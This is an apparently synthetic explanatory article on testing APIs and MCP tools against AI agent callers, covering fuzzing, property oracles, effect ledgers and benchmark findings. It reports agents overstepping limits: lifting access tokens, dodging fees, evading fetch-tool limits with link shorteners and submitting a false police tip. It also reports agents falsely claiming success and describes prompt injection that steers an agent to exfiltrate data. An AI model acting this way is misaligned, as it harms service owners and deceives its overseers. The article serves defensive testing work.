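# Testing APIs and Tools Against Callers That Behave Randomly and Can Be Steered by Attackers

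## How an AI agent differs from an ordinary API client

An application programming interface (API) is a set of requests that one program accepts from others, such as looking up an order or refunding a payment. Most programs that call APIs are ordinary code, so a developer testing an API can assume they will behave roughly as written. That assumption doesn't hold for an AI agent, which is a language model that chooses and makes requests in a loop until it has carried out a task. An agent may send different requests each time it gets the same task, and it may obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page or an email.

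Developers test for such callers with old methods, such as sending random input or deliberately breaking the network, and newer ones, such as running simulated and hostile agents against a test copy. These methods can prove only a limited amount, because the developer controls the *service* (the API or tool under test, together with the data it changes) but not the *caller* (whatever sends it requests). When the caller is an agent, ordinary software called the *scaffold* surrounds the model, shows it which tools exist and carries out its choices. Each request is a *tool call*, made of a tool name and some arguments.

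### One exchange over MCP

Many services offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. For example, a shop's refund service might offer two tools, `find_order` and `refund_order`, and a customer might ask an agent to get a refund for a broken kettle.

1. The scaffold sends the service a `tools/list` request. The service returns each tool's name, a description in plain language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes and their types.
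2. The scaffold puts this list into the model's context, the text the model works from, next to the customer's request. The model writes out a tool call: `find_order`, with the customer's email address as the argument.
3. The scaffold sends that to the service as a `tools/call` request. The service runs the tool and returns a result or an error.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the context. The model then writes another call, perhaps `refund_order`, or a final answer to the customer.

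*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, describes this loop of reasoning, acting and observing as the basis of most current agents.

The service receives the agent's tool calls but normally not the customer's words or the model's reasoning, so it can't check a refund request against what the customer wanted. What the service sends back also matters more than it does with an ordinary client, because the model acts on the text it receives. That text includes tool descriptions, error messages and order records, which may contain a delivery note typed by a third party.

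A conventional client for the same shop would have a button that runs a few lines of code. Its programmer decided which request to send, with which arguments, and what to do if no reply arrives. Given the same input and the same replies, the client sends the same requests, and its behavior changes when someone ships a new version. Such clients have bugs, and public APIs have always had to withstand malicious requests written by hand. The new difficulty with an AI agent is that it has valid credentials and acts for a real customer, but nobody decided in advance what it will request next.

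### Why the calls vary

Part of the variation is chance. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software that runs it usually draws from them at random, so one task can lead to different calls on different runs. The differences can be large. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise five times would have about a three in ten chance of seeing nothing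 wrong.

Callers also change when somebody changes the model, the scaffold or the prompt. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes: a different default for how much the model reasons, a caching optimisation that dropped earlier reasoning, and a new standing instruction meant to make it less wordy. Tools that Claude Code called in those weeks therefore had a caller that behaved differently from the month before. Anthropic's API was unaffected, so these changes did not alter agents that other developers had built directly on it.

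Small changes to a prompt can affect how well a model performs. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which switching between prompt formats with the same meaning changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is a maximum for a small, old model, so current models shouldn't be expected to vary as much. Still, a service's tool descriptions are part of the prompt, so a developer who rewrites one to make it clearer also changes the prompt of every agent that reads it.

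The remaining source is an attacker. In prompt injection, the attacker plants text where the agent will read it, and the model follows that text as an instruction. Willison (2025), commenting on a tool that let Claude fetch web pages, pointed out that such text could make the model send private data to an address the attacker chose. Anthropic had tried to reduce that risk by forbidding the model to construct its own web addresses. An agent that follows a planted instruction is a *steered caller*, which uses genuine credentials to make calls that serve the attacker.

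A tester has to handle these causes differently. Repeated runs average out chance, as long as nothing else changes. A new model or prompt can shift all the averages at once, making earlier runs a poor guide. An attacker looks for the one request that does damage rather than drawing requests at random. How easily agents give way to such attacks is a separate empirical question.

### Ordinary mistakes

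Most bad calls happen without an attacker. ToolScan, a 2024 benchmark by Kokane and colleagues, sorts models' tool-use errors into seven types, which Albayaydh and colleagues list. The table applies each type to the refund service and shows whether checking the call against the tool's schema would stop the error.

| ToolScan error type | What reaches the refund service | Does a schema check stop it? |
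|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool name | A call to a tool that does not exist | Yes |
| Wrong argument name | An unknown field, or a missing one | Yes, if the schema is strict about both |
| Wrong argument type | Text where a number belongs | Yes |
| Invalid format | A garbled call, or nothing if the scaffold cannot read it | Yes |
| Wrong argument value | A well-formed refund of the wrong order | Seldom |
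| Repeated call | A second refund request, as valid as the first | No |
| Too few calls | A refund with no lookup before it, or nothing | No |

The problems in the bottom three rows do the most damage. A service that validates its input carefully will reject many invalid requests but can still pay the wrong person. Missing information is a common cause of wrong values. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study, NoisyToolBench, in which users left out information that a tool required, and the models tended to make up a plausible value where a person might have asked. Repeated calls are a known problem in long sessions, where coding agents increasingly retry calls that have already failed.

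The best recent count of how often calls go wrong in practice comes from coding agents. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, examined 4,398 recorded runs (trajectories) of SWE-agent, a scaffold that lets a model repair software. They looked for *hallucinated* tool calls, which assume something false about the environment, such as that a missing file exists. Two researchers independently judged each candidate against the state of the workspace at that moment, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls out of 120,801 (about 8%), and 1,931 of the runs (43.9%) contained at least one.

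That last percentage mostly reflects failed runs. The sample contains 3,560 of them and only 838 successful ones, because the researchers kept one run per software issue and outcome. The rate was 46.6% among the failures and 32.3% among the successes, which is still high for runs that ended well. An agent that usually succeeds would therefore have a rate closer to a third than a half.

Missing files and wrong paths made up 43% of the hallucinated calls, and missing Python modules or symbols another 42%. Neither figure is much use to the owner of a refund API, who can learn more from the calls that broke a tool's schema. There were 1,220 of these, all in 101 runs, or about twelve per affected run. An agent that has misunderstood a tool tends to keep misunderstanding it, so a tester who counts those twelve calls as independent evidence will be too confident.

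Shan and colleagues found their candidates by searching for error messages, so their count also leaves out calls that rested on a false assumption but went through anyway. A service's developer has the most to fear from those calls. The rates won't hold for long because models change quickly, but the types of error are likely to last longer.

### Straying with nobody attacking

Besides making mistakes while attempting a task, agents do things that nobody asked for or wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude did this on real websites. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, got data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own fetch tool. Some of the sites belonged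 to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

The plainest example is a false tip that an AI agent submitted through a police web form. Anthropic had assigned a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and sent in a tip claiming to recall someone who matched the description, though the page had no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not mention forms. The model left the name and contact fields empty, which the form evidently allowed. The tip was marked as spam and went no further. The police learned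 of it in October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The request the website received was well-formed. The agent's operators had written a list of prohibitions, but the list didn't cover this request, so the only remaining defence was how the site handled an anonymous tip.

In one of the access cases, which Bot Mutiny also recounts, Claude Mythos 5 opened the settings file of a local government's online property map, took the live access tokens it contained and queried the map's server directly. In another, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and ran database queries without paying the agency's fee. Few human visitors read a map's settings file. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". A restriction that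 has held because it was tedious to get around may not hold against such a caller.

### The caller mix and the probability of failure

All this bears on what it means to call a service reliable. Reliability engineers start from the *operational profile*, here called the *caller mix*: the probability distribution of requests, and sequences of requests, in real use. They also need an *oracle*, a procedure that decides whether the service failed on a given request. Zhao combines the two into the probability of failure on demand, a quantity that comes from safety engineering, where it concerns dangerous failures. Write P(x) for the probability that the next request is x, and F(x) for the oracle's verdict, 1 if the service fails on x and 0 if it does not. Then

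PFD = Σ F(x) · P(x)

with the sum running over every possible request. The formula assumes that the service responds to x in the same way every time and that the oracle is right. For a service with memory, x therefore has to include the state in which the request arrives: a refund for an order that has already had one is a different x from a first refund.

Suppose the refund service's only fault is that it pays again when it receives the same refund request twice. The probabilities below are invented.

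| Request | F(x) | P(x), conventional client | P(x), agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0 | 0.9000 | 0.70 |
| Refund an order for the first time | 0 | 0.0999 | 0.25 |
| Refund an order already refunded | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Probability of failure on demand | | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

The conventional client waits after a timeout, as its author programmed it to, and triggers a double payment once in 10,000 requests. The agent retries instead, and triggers one in every 20 requests. The service has the same code and the same fault in both columns, but it fails 500 times as often for the agent. An attacker who steers the caller could make it send only the third request, which would raise the probability of a double payment to 1. Zhao therefore treats security as needing a separate argument, which a reliability figure can support but not replace.

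Real software has many faults that a new kind of caller could expose. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that came up, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Leaving such a fault unfixed is sensible while usage stays the same. But that rate depends on how customers used the products as well as on the code, and an agent that combines calls in ways those customers never did might trigger the same fault within a week.

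When the caller mix is unknown, so are the weights in the sum. The developer can still establish F(x) for any request that a test sends. But if the service fails on even one possible request and handles another correctly, its probability of failure could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on who calls. A larger test run does not solve this because, as Zhao notes, more observations reduce sampling error but do not correct for a test mix that differs from real use. Reweighting the results could correct for the difference, but it requires the real mix, which is unknown. Logs can supply the mix of last month's callers, but that mix holds only until the next change of model or prompt. A new caller does not change F(x), so the refund service will pay twice on a repeated request, whoever sends it, until somebody fixes the code.

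## Writing down what must hold whoever calls

A developer can decide what the service must never do without knowing what callers will send. In the formula for the probability of failure, callers determine P(x), and the developer determines F(x), the verdict on each request, by writing down what counts as a failure. The developer does this with *properties*, statements about the service that must be true after every call, whether the service accepted or refused it. Tests that use random requests, simulated agents or hostile agents all need properties, because without them a test can send thousands of calls without showing whether the service failed on any of them.

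A useful property depends only on what the service can observe. For example, the service can check that "refunds on a charge never exceed the charge" using only its own records. The check works the same way whether the caller is a careful agent, a confused agent that has made up an argument, or a caller steered by an attacker. "Refund only customers whom the shop promised a refund" is a sensible policy, but the service can't check it because it has no access to the promise.

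### A billing service and its properties

Suppose a company runs a billing service for many shops. Each shop has an account, and the shop's agent calls the service with that account's credentials. The service offers four tools:

- `create_charge` takes an order number, a customer and an amount, and charges the customer's card.
- `refund` takes a charge and an amount, and pays back all or part of the charge.
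- `list_charges` returns a customer's charges.
- `send_receipt` emails the customer a receipt for a charge.

The service keeps its records in a database, while an outside card processor moves the money. Five properties should hold whoever calls:

1. Refund limit: for every charge c, the refunds r₁, r₂, … that the service has committed against it satisfy Σ rᵢ ≤ amount(c), and every rᵢ is greater than zero.
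2. Ownership: a call made with one account's credentials reads and changes only the records of that account's own customers.
3. Single charge: for each account and order number, the service commits at most one charge.
4. Daily cap: for each account, the refunds committed in any period of 24 hours total at most €1,000.
5. Clean rejection: if the service refuses a call, the billing records and the money are exactly where they were before.

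Small details in the wording of these properties matter. If refunds could be negative, a caller could refund −€100 and then €150 on a €50 charge, and the total would still not exceed the charge. A cap per calendar day would let a caller refund €1,000 just before midnight and another €1,000 just after. Whoever writes the single-charge property must decide whether a shop may charge an order again after refunding it in full (as written, it may not). A timeout differs from a refusal because the charge may have gone through even though the caller got no answer.

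A service that refused every call would satisfy all five properties, so the tests also need calls that must succeed. For example, if the owner asks for €20 back on an unrefunded €50 charge, the service must commit one refund of €20.

An agent can also refund the wrong €40 order without breaking any of these properties, because nothing in the service's records marks that refund as wrong. The cap limits the cost of such mistakes, or of an attacker who steers the agent, to €1,000 per account in any 24 hours.

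### Kinds of property

Other services will need other properties, but most fall into the same five kinds. Each kind has an oracle that a developer can build.

| Kind | In the billing service | Usable oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | A refund amount is a positive number | Server errors and schema checks |
| Authorization | Ownership | The same calls from two accounts |
| Conservation of quantities | Refund limit | State before and after, plus a ledger of effects |
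| Limits on total effect | Single charge, daily cap | Counts and sums over the ledger |
| Errors a caller can act on | Clean rejection, and a refusal that gives the true reason | The error compared with the state |

Researchers have built many automatic checks for REST APIs, the most common type of web API, in which callers read and change records with standard requests such as GET (read), POST (create) and PUT (replace). For input validation, the easiest oracle to apply is the response code: 2xx for success, 4xx for an error in the request, and 5xx for a failure in the service. A web server usually survives a bug that would crash an ordinary program, so testing tools commonly treat a code of 500 like a crash, according to *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios* (Sahin and Arcuri, 2026). A schema check compares the reply with the format that the service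 has published. Robustness tests deliberately send invalid data, such as "twenty" as a refund amount, and report a fault unless the reply is a 4xx.

Because these checks require no knowledge of billing, they are easy to automate but miss most of what can go wrong. *MASTOR* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public API for country data that also accepts donations. The API sends a charge to the card processor Stripe, then returns status code 202 with a fixed message. If a bug changed the amount or the currency, the reply would be the same.

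Testing ownership takes two accounts. Account A creates a charge and reads it back. Account B then tries to list it, refund it and send its receipt, and must fail each time. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2026) describes how such tests were automated in EvoMaster, a tool that generates API requests. EvoMaster needs only a description of the API and logins for at least two users. An older tool, RESTler, treated any access to another user's records as a fault, which raises false alarms where administrators have wider rights. EvoMaster instead infers the access rules from the refusals it observes. The billing developer already knows the rules, so they can write a test that requires every attempt by account B to fail.

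Refusals can leak information too. Sahin and colleagues report a fault if some requests for a type of record return "forbidden" and others return "not found", because an outsider could use the difference to work out which records exist. An agent that tries one charge number after another would find the real ones this way.

### Comparing state before and after

To check conservation, the test harness (the program that drives the service during a test) has to check what changed in the service's state as well as the reply. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to grade agents on 224 tasks in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It treats an API as a function that takes a request and a state and returns a new state and an output. Its harness copies the database tables before and after each task, then lists every row that the task added, deleted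 or modified. Each task comes with a list of expected changes. Under the paper's "closed-world" rule, any other change fails the whole task, unless it affects only fields that the task explicitly ignores, such as timestamps.

The same comparison can test a service if the harness sends the calls itself. When an owner refunds €20 of a €50 charge, the service should add one refund and reduce the refundable balance from €50 to €30. If the call also changed another customer's balance, the check would fail, even though nobody had thought to test for that. If the service refuses a call, no changes are expected.

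Testers without access to the database have to read the state through the API. To check rejected updates, Sahin and Arcuri read a record, send an update that the service refuses, and read the record again. Because some fields change by themselves, Sahin and Arcuri report a fault only if a value has disappeared or now equals the one in the refused request. This rule avoids false alarms but would miss an important billing fault. If a refused refund of €20 still cut the balance from €50 to €30, the new balance would not match any value in the request.

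Sahin and Arcuri ran this check and eight others on 36 open-source APIs and found 166 faults, none of them a rejected update with side effects. About 80% were mismatches between the operations an API listed as available and those in its published description. The check did catch a rejected update with side effects when they planted one in a small artificial API. They suggest that the fault is rare because most services validate the whole request and then save everything in one database transaction. They think it is more likely where a service updates several outside systems in turn without validating everything first. A billing service that writes to both a database and a card processor is at risk of this, so the absence of the fault in these 36 APIs is weak evidence that such a service is safe.

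### Keeping a ledger of effects

Comparing states can miss an effect that happens twice. Suppose the refund code marks a charge as "refunded" and tells the processor to pay the customer. If the code runs twice, the charge is still marked "refunded", but the customer has received the money twice. τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, grades agents by the final state. The Rubicon experiment, cited in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), showed that the benchmark's scorer accepts a duplicated refund.

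The remedy is an *effect ledger*, a record of every change the service committed, kept separate from what the caller reports. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) grades agents with such a ledger as well as the usual state check. To test the billing service, the developer can replace the card processor and the mail server with stand-ins that log each payment and receipt.

The code under test shouldn't write this ledger. If faulty refund code pays twice but records one payment, a ledger built from its records will repeat the error. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, therefore placed the oracle on the system that receives the action, separate from the log kept by the software under test.

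With a ledger, the harness can check the remaining properties with simple arithmetic. For the single-charge property, it counts the charges per order. For the daily cap, it goes through the refunds in chronological order and, at each one, adds up that account's refunds over the preceding 24 hours. It has to do this over the whole test, because a hundred refunds of €11 exceed the cap even though each is acceptable alone.

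### Errors a caller can act on

Agents act on error messages, so the messages need testing like the rest of the service's behavior. A good error message for an excessive refund would identify the invalid argument, give the refundable balance, and state that no money has moved. The harness can trigger each kind of refusal and check the message against the database and the ledger. The worst error message reports that a charge failed when it actually went through, because a sensible caller would then try again.

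Returning the wrong status code also does harm. Sahin and colleagues count it as a fault if a user with valid credentials gets a 401 ("not authenticated") when a 403 ("not permitted") is correct, because the user may waste time trying to fix a login that works. An agent could make the same mistake more quickly.

Agents can make use of good errors. Pysklo and colleagues found that, of the errors agents made in their tasks, malformed requests and faulty code were the easiest to recover from. Agents with the relevant documentation recovered in 54.8% of such runs. Simply repeating a failed call was correlated with lower scores for eight of the nine models tested. Harder tasks may cause both, but an error that indicates whether a retry can help would at least give the agent a reason to stop.

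### Why agents and model judges make weaker oracles

Agents often report success when they have failed, so a test can't rely on asking the agent whether the refund went through, even though that would be easier. In one of the Agent-Diff tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organize files into a shared hub in Box. It had no documentation, tried the wrong part of the API, got an empty reply, and then reported that it had finished.

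Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents falsely claim success, using 9,876 runs of τ²-bench by eight families of models. The agent claimed success in 45–48% of the failed airline and retail tasks. False success occurred in about 6% of all runs, including telecom tasks. The rate was 75.8% among failed runs of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, but that figure covers older models and only those runs in which the agent explicitly recorded whether it had succeeded.

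The rate also depends on circumstances the service's developer doesn't control. In a test of nine deployed agents, *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. An attacker who steers the agent may also dictate its report.

Advani found that models judging outcomes from transcripts were poor at telling false successes from real ones, even though a second model sounds more independent. He tested five judge models with five different prompts and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5. No combination scored above 0.65, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to believe confident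 language.

The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and today's models may well do better. But a transcript of the duplicated refund could look identical to that of a correct one, in which case no judge could tell them apart from the transcript alone. A judge with access to the ledger could, but only because the ledger records the duplicate. Model judges are more useful for questions that can't be answered by checking state, such as whether an error message is clear.

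### Having models write the oracles

Models can also help before the test runs, by writing checks that ordinary code then carries out. In MASTOR, several language-model agents read a service's source code and write such checks, called oracles. For each operation, one agent reads all the files the operation depends on and extracts its inputs, constraints and possible replies. Other agents turn these into checks on response codes and fields, or on sequences of operations, such as creating a record and then reading it back. A different model reviews the checks and suggests improvements, the first model revises them once, and fixed rules discard any that are malformed.

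Deng and colleagues evaluated MASTOR's checks, or oracles, with *mutation testing*, which means planting small faults in the code, such as a reversed comparison, and counting how many make at least one check fail. MASTOR wrote 10,022 oracles for 13 open-source Java APIs with 296 operations. These caught 5,064 of the 6,719 faults that the tests reached (75.4%). The tests never reached another 4,256 faults, nearly a third of which were in a single grammar checker. If all of those count as missed, the oracles caught 46% of the faults.

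On a sample of 50 operations, without sequence checks, MASTOR caught an average of 69.9% of the reached faults. A single prompt with the same source code caught 39.8%, and SATORI, a tool that reads only the API's published description, caught 20.5%. Sequence checks made up 2.6% of the full set, but removing them lowered the average score by 3.7 percentage points. The median cost was $0.56 per API.

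MASTOR's weakness is that it derives its oracles from the code, so, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, they may accept behavior that the code consistently gets wrong. If the billing developer forgot to implement the daily cap, the code would give MASTOR no basis for writing a check for it. Such oracles are good at catching later changes to a service that already works, but the five billing properties have to come from somebody who knows what the service is for.

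*RESTestBench* (Kogler, Dornauer and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when models start from such statements instead. The benchmark has three services and 106 requirements, each written in a vague version that gives only the aim and a precise version that spells out the setup, the calls and the expected values. The researchers also made 228 faults by hand, each breaking a particular requirement. In one, a list of users contains all the right email addresses but assigns them to the wrong people, so a test that only looks for the addresses will pass.

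Ten models each wrote one test per requirement without contacting the service. When the requirements were precise, their tests caught between 13% and 92% of the faults, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest. When the requirements were vague, scores typically fell by 26 to 40 points, and the strongest models caught only about half of the faults. Current models would probably score higher, but even a strong model has to guess what a vague requirement leaves out.

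Kogler and colleagues then let the models run their tests against the service and revise them up to three times. This helped most with vague requirements, where GPT-5 Nano's score rose by 29 points to 80%. But the service in those runs was correct. When it contained a fault, every model wrote weaker tests, probably because the model adjusted the expected results to match the fault. With precise requirements, four of the ten models did better with no access to the service than with access to a faulty one. A developer who wants a model to turn the billing properties into tests should therefore state those properties as exactly as possible, and be wary of letting the model adjust the expected results to whatever the service returns.

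The same method works on any test suite, whatever its origin. The developer removes the refund-limit check from a copy of the billing service, runs the tests and sees whether any fail, then does the same for the other four properties. If the tests still pass with a check missing, either they never send a call that would break the property or their oracle doesn't detect the damage.

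## Fuzzing the interface directly

Once the properties and their oracles exist, the developer needs requests to check them on. The cheapest source is a *fuzzer*, a program that automatically generates requests, many of them slightly wrong, and sends them to the service. A fuzzer needs no language model, so it can send hundreds of thousands of requests an hour at almost no cost. The developer can therefore establish F(x), the verdict on a request x, for many requests that no caller has sent yet.

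### The fuzzing loop

A run against a test copy of the billing service, with stand-ins for the card processor and the mail server, goes like this:

1. Read the interface. A REST API usually has an OpenAPI file, which lists its operations, their parameters and their replies in a form that programs can read. For an MCP server, the reply to `tools/list` serves the same purpose.
2. Generate requests. Some follow the schema exactly. Others break it in one place, such as a refund of "twenty", or one with no amount at all.
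3. Fill in identifiers. A random charge number almost never matches a real charge, so the service would reject nearly every refund at the first check. The fuzzer therefore calls `create_charge` or `list_charges`, stores the charge numbers from the replies and uses them in later calls.
4. Send each request with valid credentials, and log in again whenever a token expires.
5. Apply the oracles. Fuzzers come with general checks, such as one for server errors. The developer adds the five billing properties, which the harness checks against the database and the ledger.
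6. Keep any request that caused something new, such as a status code that `refund` had not returned before, and build further requests by altering it.
7. Minimise each failure. The fuzzer resets the state, leaves out one call or field and replays the rest. If the failure still occurs, that part was unnecessary. A failure that took forty calls may shrink to two.

Step 6 also determines which tests the developer ends up with. In *Web Fuzzing Commons, Dataset, Guidelines and Evaluations to Support Experimentation*, Sahin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that fuzzers made up to 572,000 calls in an hour, which is too many to keep as a test suite.

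Step 3 can do damage in a shared test environment, because a fuzzer with administrator rights may delete records that other tests rely on. *Fuzzing REST APIs in Industry* (Arcuri, Poth and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvoMaster therefore uses the identifiers it collects only for reading. A billing developer with a private test environment has no reason to accept that limit, because the write calls are the ones that move money.

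### Black-box and white-box fuzzing

A *black-box* fuzzer observes only requests and replies. It needs the schema, the service's address and some logins, and it can test a service written in any language. A *white-box* fuzzer also monitors the code as it runs, so it can detect when a request reaches a new line of code even if the reply looks the same as before. It needs access to the code and a way to start, stop and reset the service.

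Three fuzzers come up most often in the research:

- RESTler, from Microsoft, works out which operations produce an identifier that others need, and builds sequences of calls in that order.
- Schemathesis derives its requests and many of its checks from the API's schema.
- EvoMaster uses evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters the most successful requests. It has a black-box mode and a white-box mode. The white-box mode works on services that run on the Java virtual machine, and the user has to write a small driver program for it. *Search-Based Fuzzing For RESTful APIs That Use MongoDB* (2025) describes it as the only open-source white-box fuzzer for REST APIs that its authors knew of.

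White-box access helps most where the right input is hard to guess. Suppose the refund code treats charges more than a year old differently. A black-box fuzzer will test the code for old charges only if the test database contains one. EvoMaster's white-box mode analyses the service's database queries and generates data that makes them return results. On one API in the study by Sahin and colleagues, giving EvoMaster a login raised black-box code coverage by 0.1 percentage points. Earlier work with white-box techniques had improved coverage of that API by over 20%.

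Black-box runs may also stop improving sooner. Arcuri and colleagues recommend at least an hour for white-box fuzzing, which they call an educated guess, but suspect that a black-box run may gain little after five or ten minutes.

### Coverage and fault counts

Researchers usually compare fuzzers by coverage. Operation coverage is the share of an API's operations that returned a success code (2xx) at least once, and line coverage is the share of lines of code that ran. Sahin and colleagues measured both in two rounds. In 2025 they ran six fuzzers for an hour on each of 36 APIs, without logins. In late 2026 they ran four fuzzers for ten minutes on each of 56 APIs, with logins where needed. They repeated every run ten times. The table gives averages per API and leaves out three academic prototypes from the 2025 round, which all had lower line coverage than RESTler and Schemathesis.

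| Fuzzer | Operations with a success, 2025 | Lines run, 2025 | Operations with a success, 2026 | Lines run, 2026 | Operations that returned a 500, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATS | – | – | 72.4% | 50.0% | 34.3 |
| Schemathesis | 17.8% | 25.9% | 69.5% | 49.4% | 28.2 |
| EvoMaster (black-box) | 47.4% | 42.3% | 58.5% | 43.6% | 14.0 |
| WuppieFuzz | – | – | 31.0% | 30.0% | 4.3 |
| RESTler | 23.6% | 27.6% | – | – | – |

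The 2025 line figures look better than they are, because simply starting the APIs ran 15.1% of the lines.

Schemathesis improved greatly between the rounds, partly because its developers fixed how it handles address prefixes. Many APIs put a common prefix such as `/v2` in front of every address. In 2025 Schemathesis did not work out that prefix from the schema, so on some APIs it called addresses that did not exist. Logging in also affects results, and on 15 APIs that require it, it raised EvoMaster's average line coverage from 26.2% to 35.5%. The ranking also depends on which APIs are tested. Sahin and colleagues show that RESTler would have come first on a hand-picked six of the 36. For a developer choosing a fuzzer, the ranking matters less than whether the fuzzer's calls to their own service succeed at all.

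In 2026 the fuzzers also reported faults in 52 categories. The averages for each API add up to about 18,400 for CATS, 6,700 for Schemathesis, 2,900 for EvoMaster and 2,200 for WuppieFuzz. These totals may include false alarms, and they are not counts of separate bugs. Nearly two thirds of the CATS total came from three categories: server errors, stack traces in replies, and a missing header on one type of refusal.

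CATS reported that 52 of the 56 APIs had accepted at least one request that their own schemas forbid. If these reports are mostly right, few services fully enforce the schema checks that should stop an AI agent's simplest mistakes.

High coverage is weak evidence that a property holds. If nobody wrote the check for the refund limit, a single €20 refund could run every line of the refund code, because a missing check has no lines to cover. Estimating how many faults a run missed is a separate, statistical problem.

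The tests that a fuzzer saves may also perform worse when rerun than they did in the original run. When Sahin and colleagues reran about 54,600 tests that EvoMaster had generated, a fifth of them failed, and average line coverage fell from 45.5% to 37.1%. Some tests failed because they used a recorded timestamp as the expected value, and others because they depended on a record that an earlier test had deleted.

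### What engineers had to add

Volkswagen's use of EvoMaster, which Arcuri and colleagues followed from 2023 to 2026, shows that a black-box fuzzer needs a lot of help. The engineers' most urgent request was a way to supply realistic data, such as the identifiers of users in the test database. EvoMaster's developers let them add examples to the OpenAPI file, along with links stating that one operation's output is another's input. At first the examples had no effect because the schemas were invalid. EvoMaster now warns users about invalid schemas.

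Other requests were about running the tool in a real company. Some login tokens lasted only five minutes, so EvoMaster needed a way to renew them. The test environment had defences against floods of traffic, so EvoMaster had to limit its requests per minute. A test that registered a new user would fail the second time because the name was taken, so EvoMaster now tries to delete whatever a test creates. Engineers also wanted descriptive test names and summaries, because they had to check every generated test by hand.

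Volkswagen evaluated the results on four APIs. Two, which handle logins and user accounts, already had thorough suites totaling 72 handwritten tests. In early 2026, EvoMaster generated 84 tests for these two. Engineers accepted 60 as equivalent to handwritten tests, kept 19 that covered new scenarios and threw away five. The generated tests still missed 12 handwritten scenarios, down from 16 in 2024. For a third API, which had only a basic schema, EvoMaster produced 11 of the 14 tests the engineers wanted. The other three involved wrong access data, a wrong content type and a skipped refresh request, all mistakes an agent could make. The fourth API had no reference suite, and the study gives no counts for it.

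Volkswagen also invited 11 specialists in AI-assisted testing, in teams from four other companies, to test the first two APIs. They had three hours and could use any tools, and all but one team used language models. No team's tests matched EvoMaster's in both quantity and quality. One team produced more than 150 tests, but many of them passed on any status code from 200 to 499, whether the API had accepted the request or rejected it.

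The comparison favours EvoMaster somewhat. The reference list of 91 scenarios included the 19 that EvoMaster had discovered, and several of the authors develop the tool. The teams also used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and would probably do better with today's models.

The generated tests still did not reflect knowledge of the business. Engineers wanted to test particular chains of calls from particular database states, but an OpenAPI file can't describe these well. Arazzo, a newer format, can describe such workflows, and Arcuri and colleagues suggest that fuzzers could start from them. For the billing service, somebody would still have to write down that a shop charges an order before refunding it.

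### Robustness tests written by models

Language models can also write the invalid requests, which ordinary code then sends. In *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications*, Tigulla and Vieira (2026) tried this on two demonstration web shops built from many small services. They gave seven prompts to three open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, which produced 38 usable runs with 663 tests. They counted any status code of 500 or above as a failure.

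Grouping the failures by operation, parameter and type of error gave nine *failure modes* in one shop and 14 in the other. The best single run found five of the nine and eight of the 14. Varying the prompt helped more than changing the model. When the prompt listed exactly which errors to try, all the models found the same failures, so running a second model revealed no new ones.

When the prompt only said to replace a parameter with "null", all three models sent an empty value, and none left the parameter out. The two errors take different paths through the code, and in one shop both caused crashes. The models tested the missing parameter only after seeing an example, whereas a conventional fuzzer can try both errors every time.

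A prompt with almost no guidance led one model to remove an item from a shopping cart without logging in, which crashed the service. Only three of the 20 runs on that shop found this failure. None of the prompts that focused on bad parameter values triggered it, because the parameters were valid and the fault lay in the session state.

Tigulla and Vieira compiled the list of failure modes from the runs, so the scores don't penalize any run for a failure that all of them missed. In the second shop, two broken supporting services timed out on every request, which may have caused many of the checkout failures regardless of input. The study also didn't run an ordinary fuzzer for comparison, so it gives stronger support for using a model to add ideas to a fuzzer's list of errors than for replacing the fuzzer.

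### Fuzzing MCP servers

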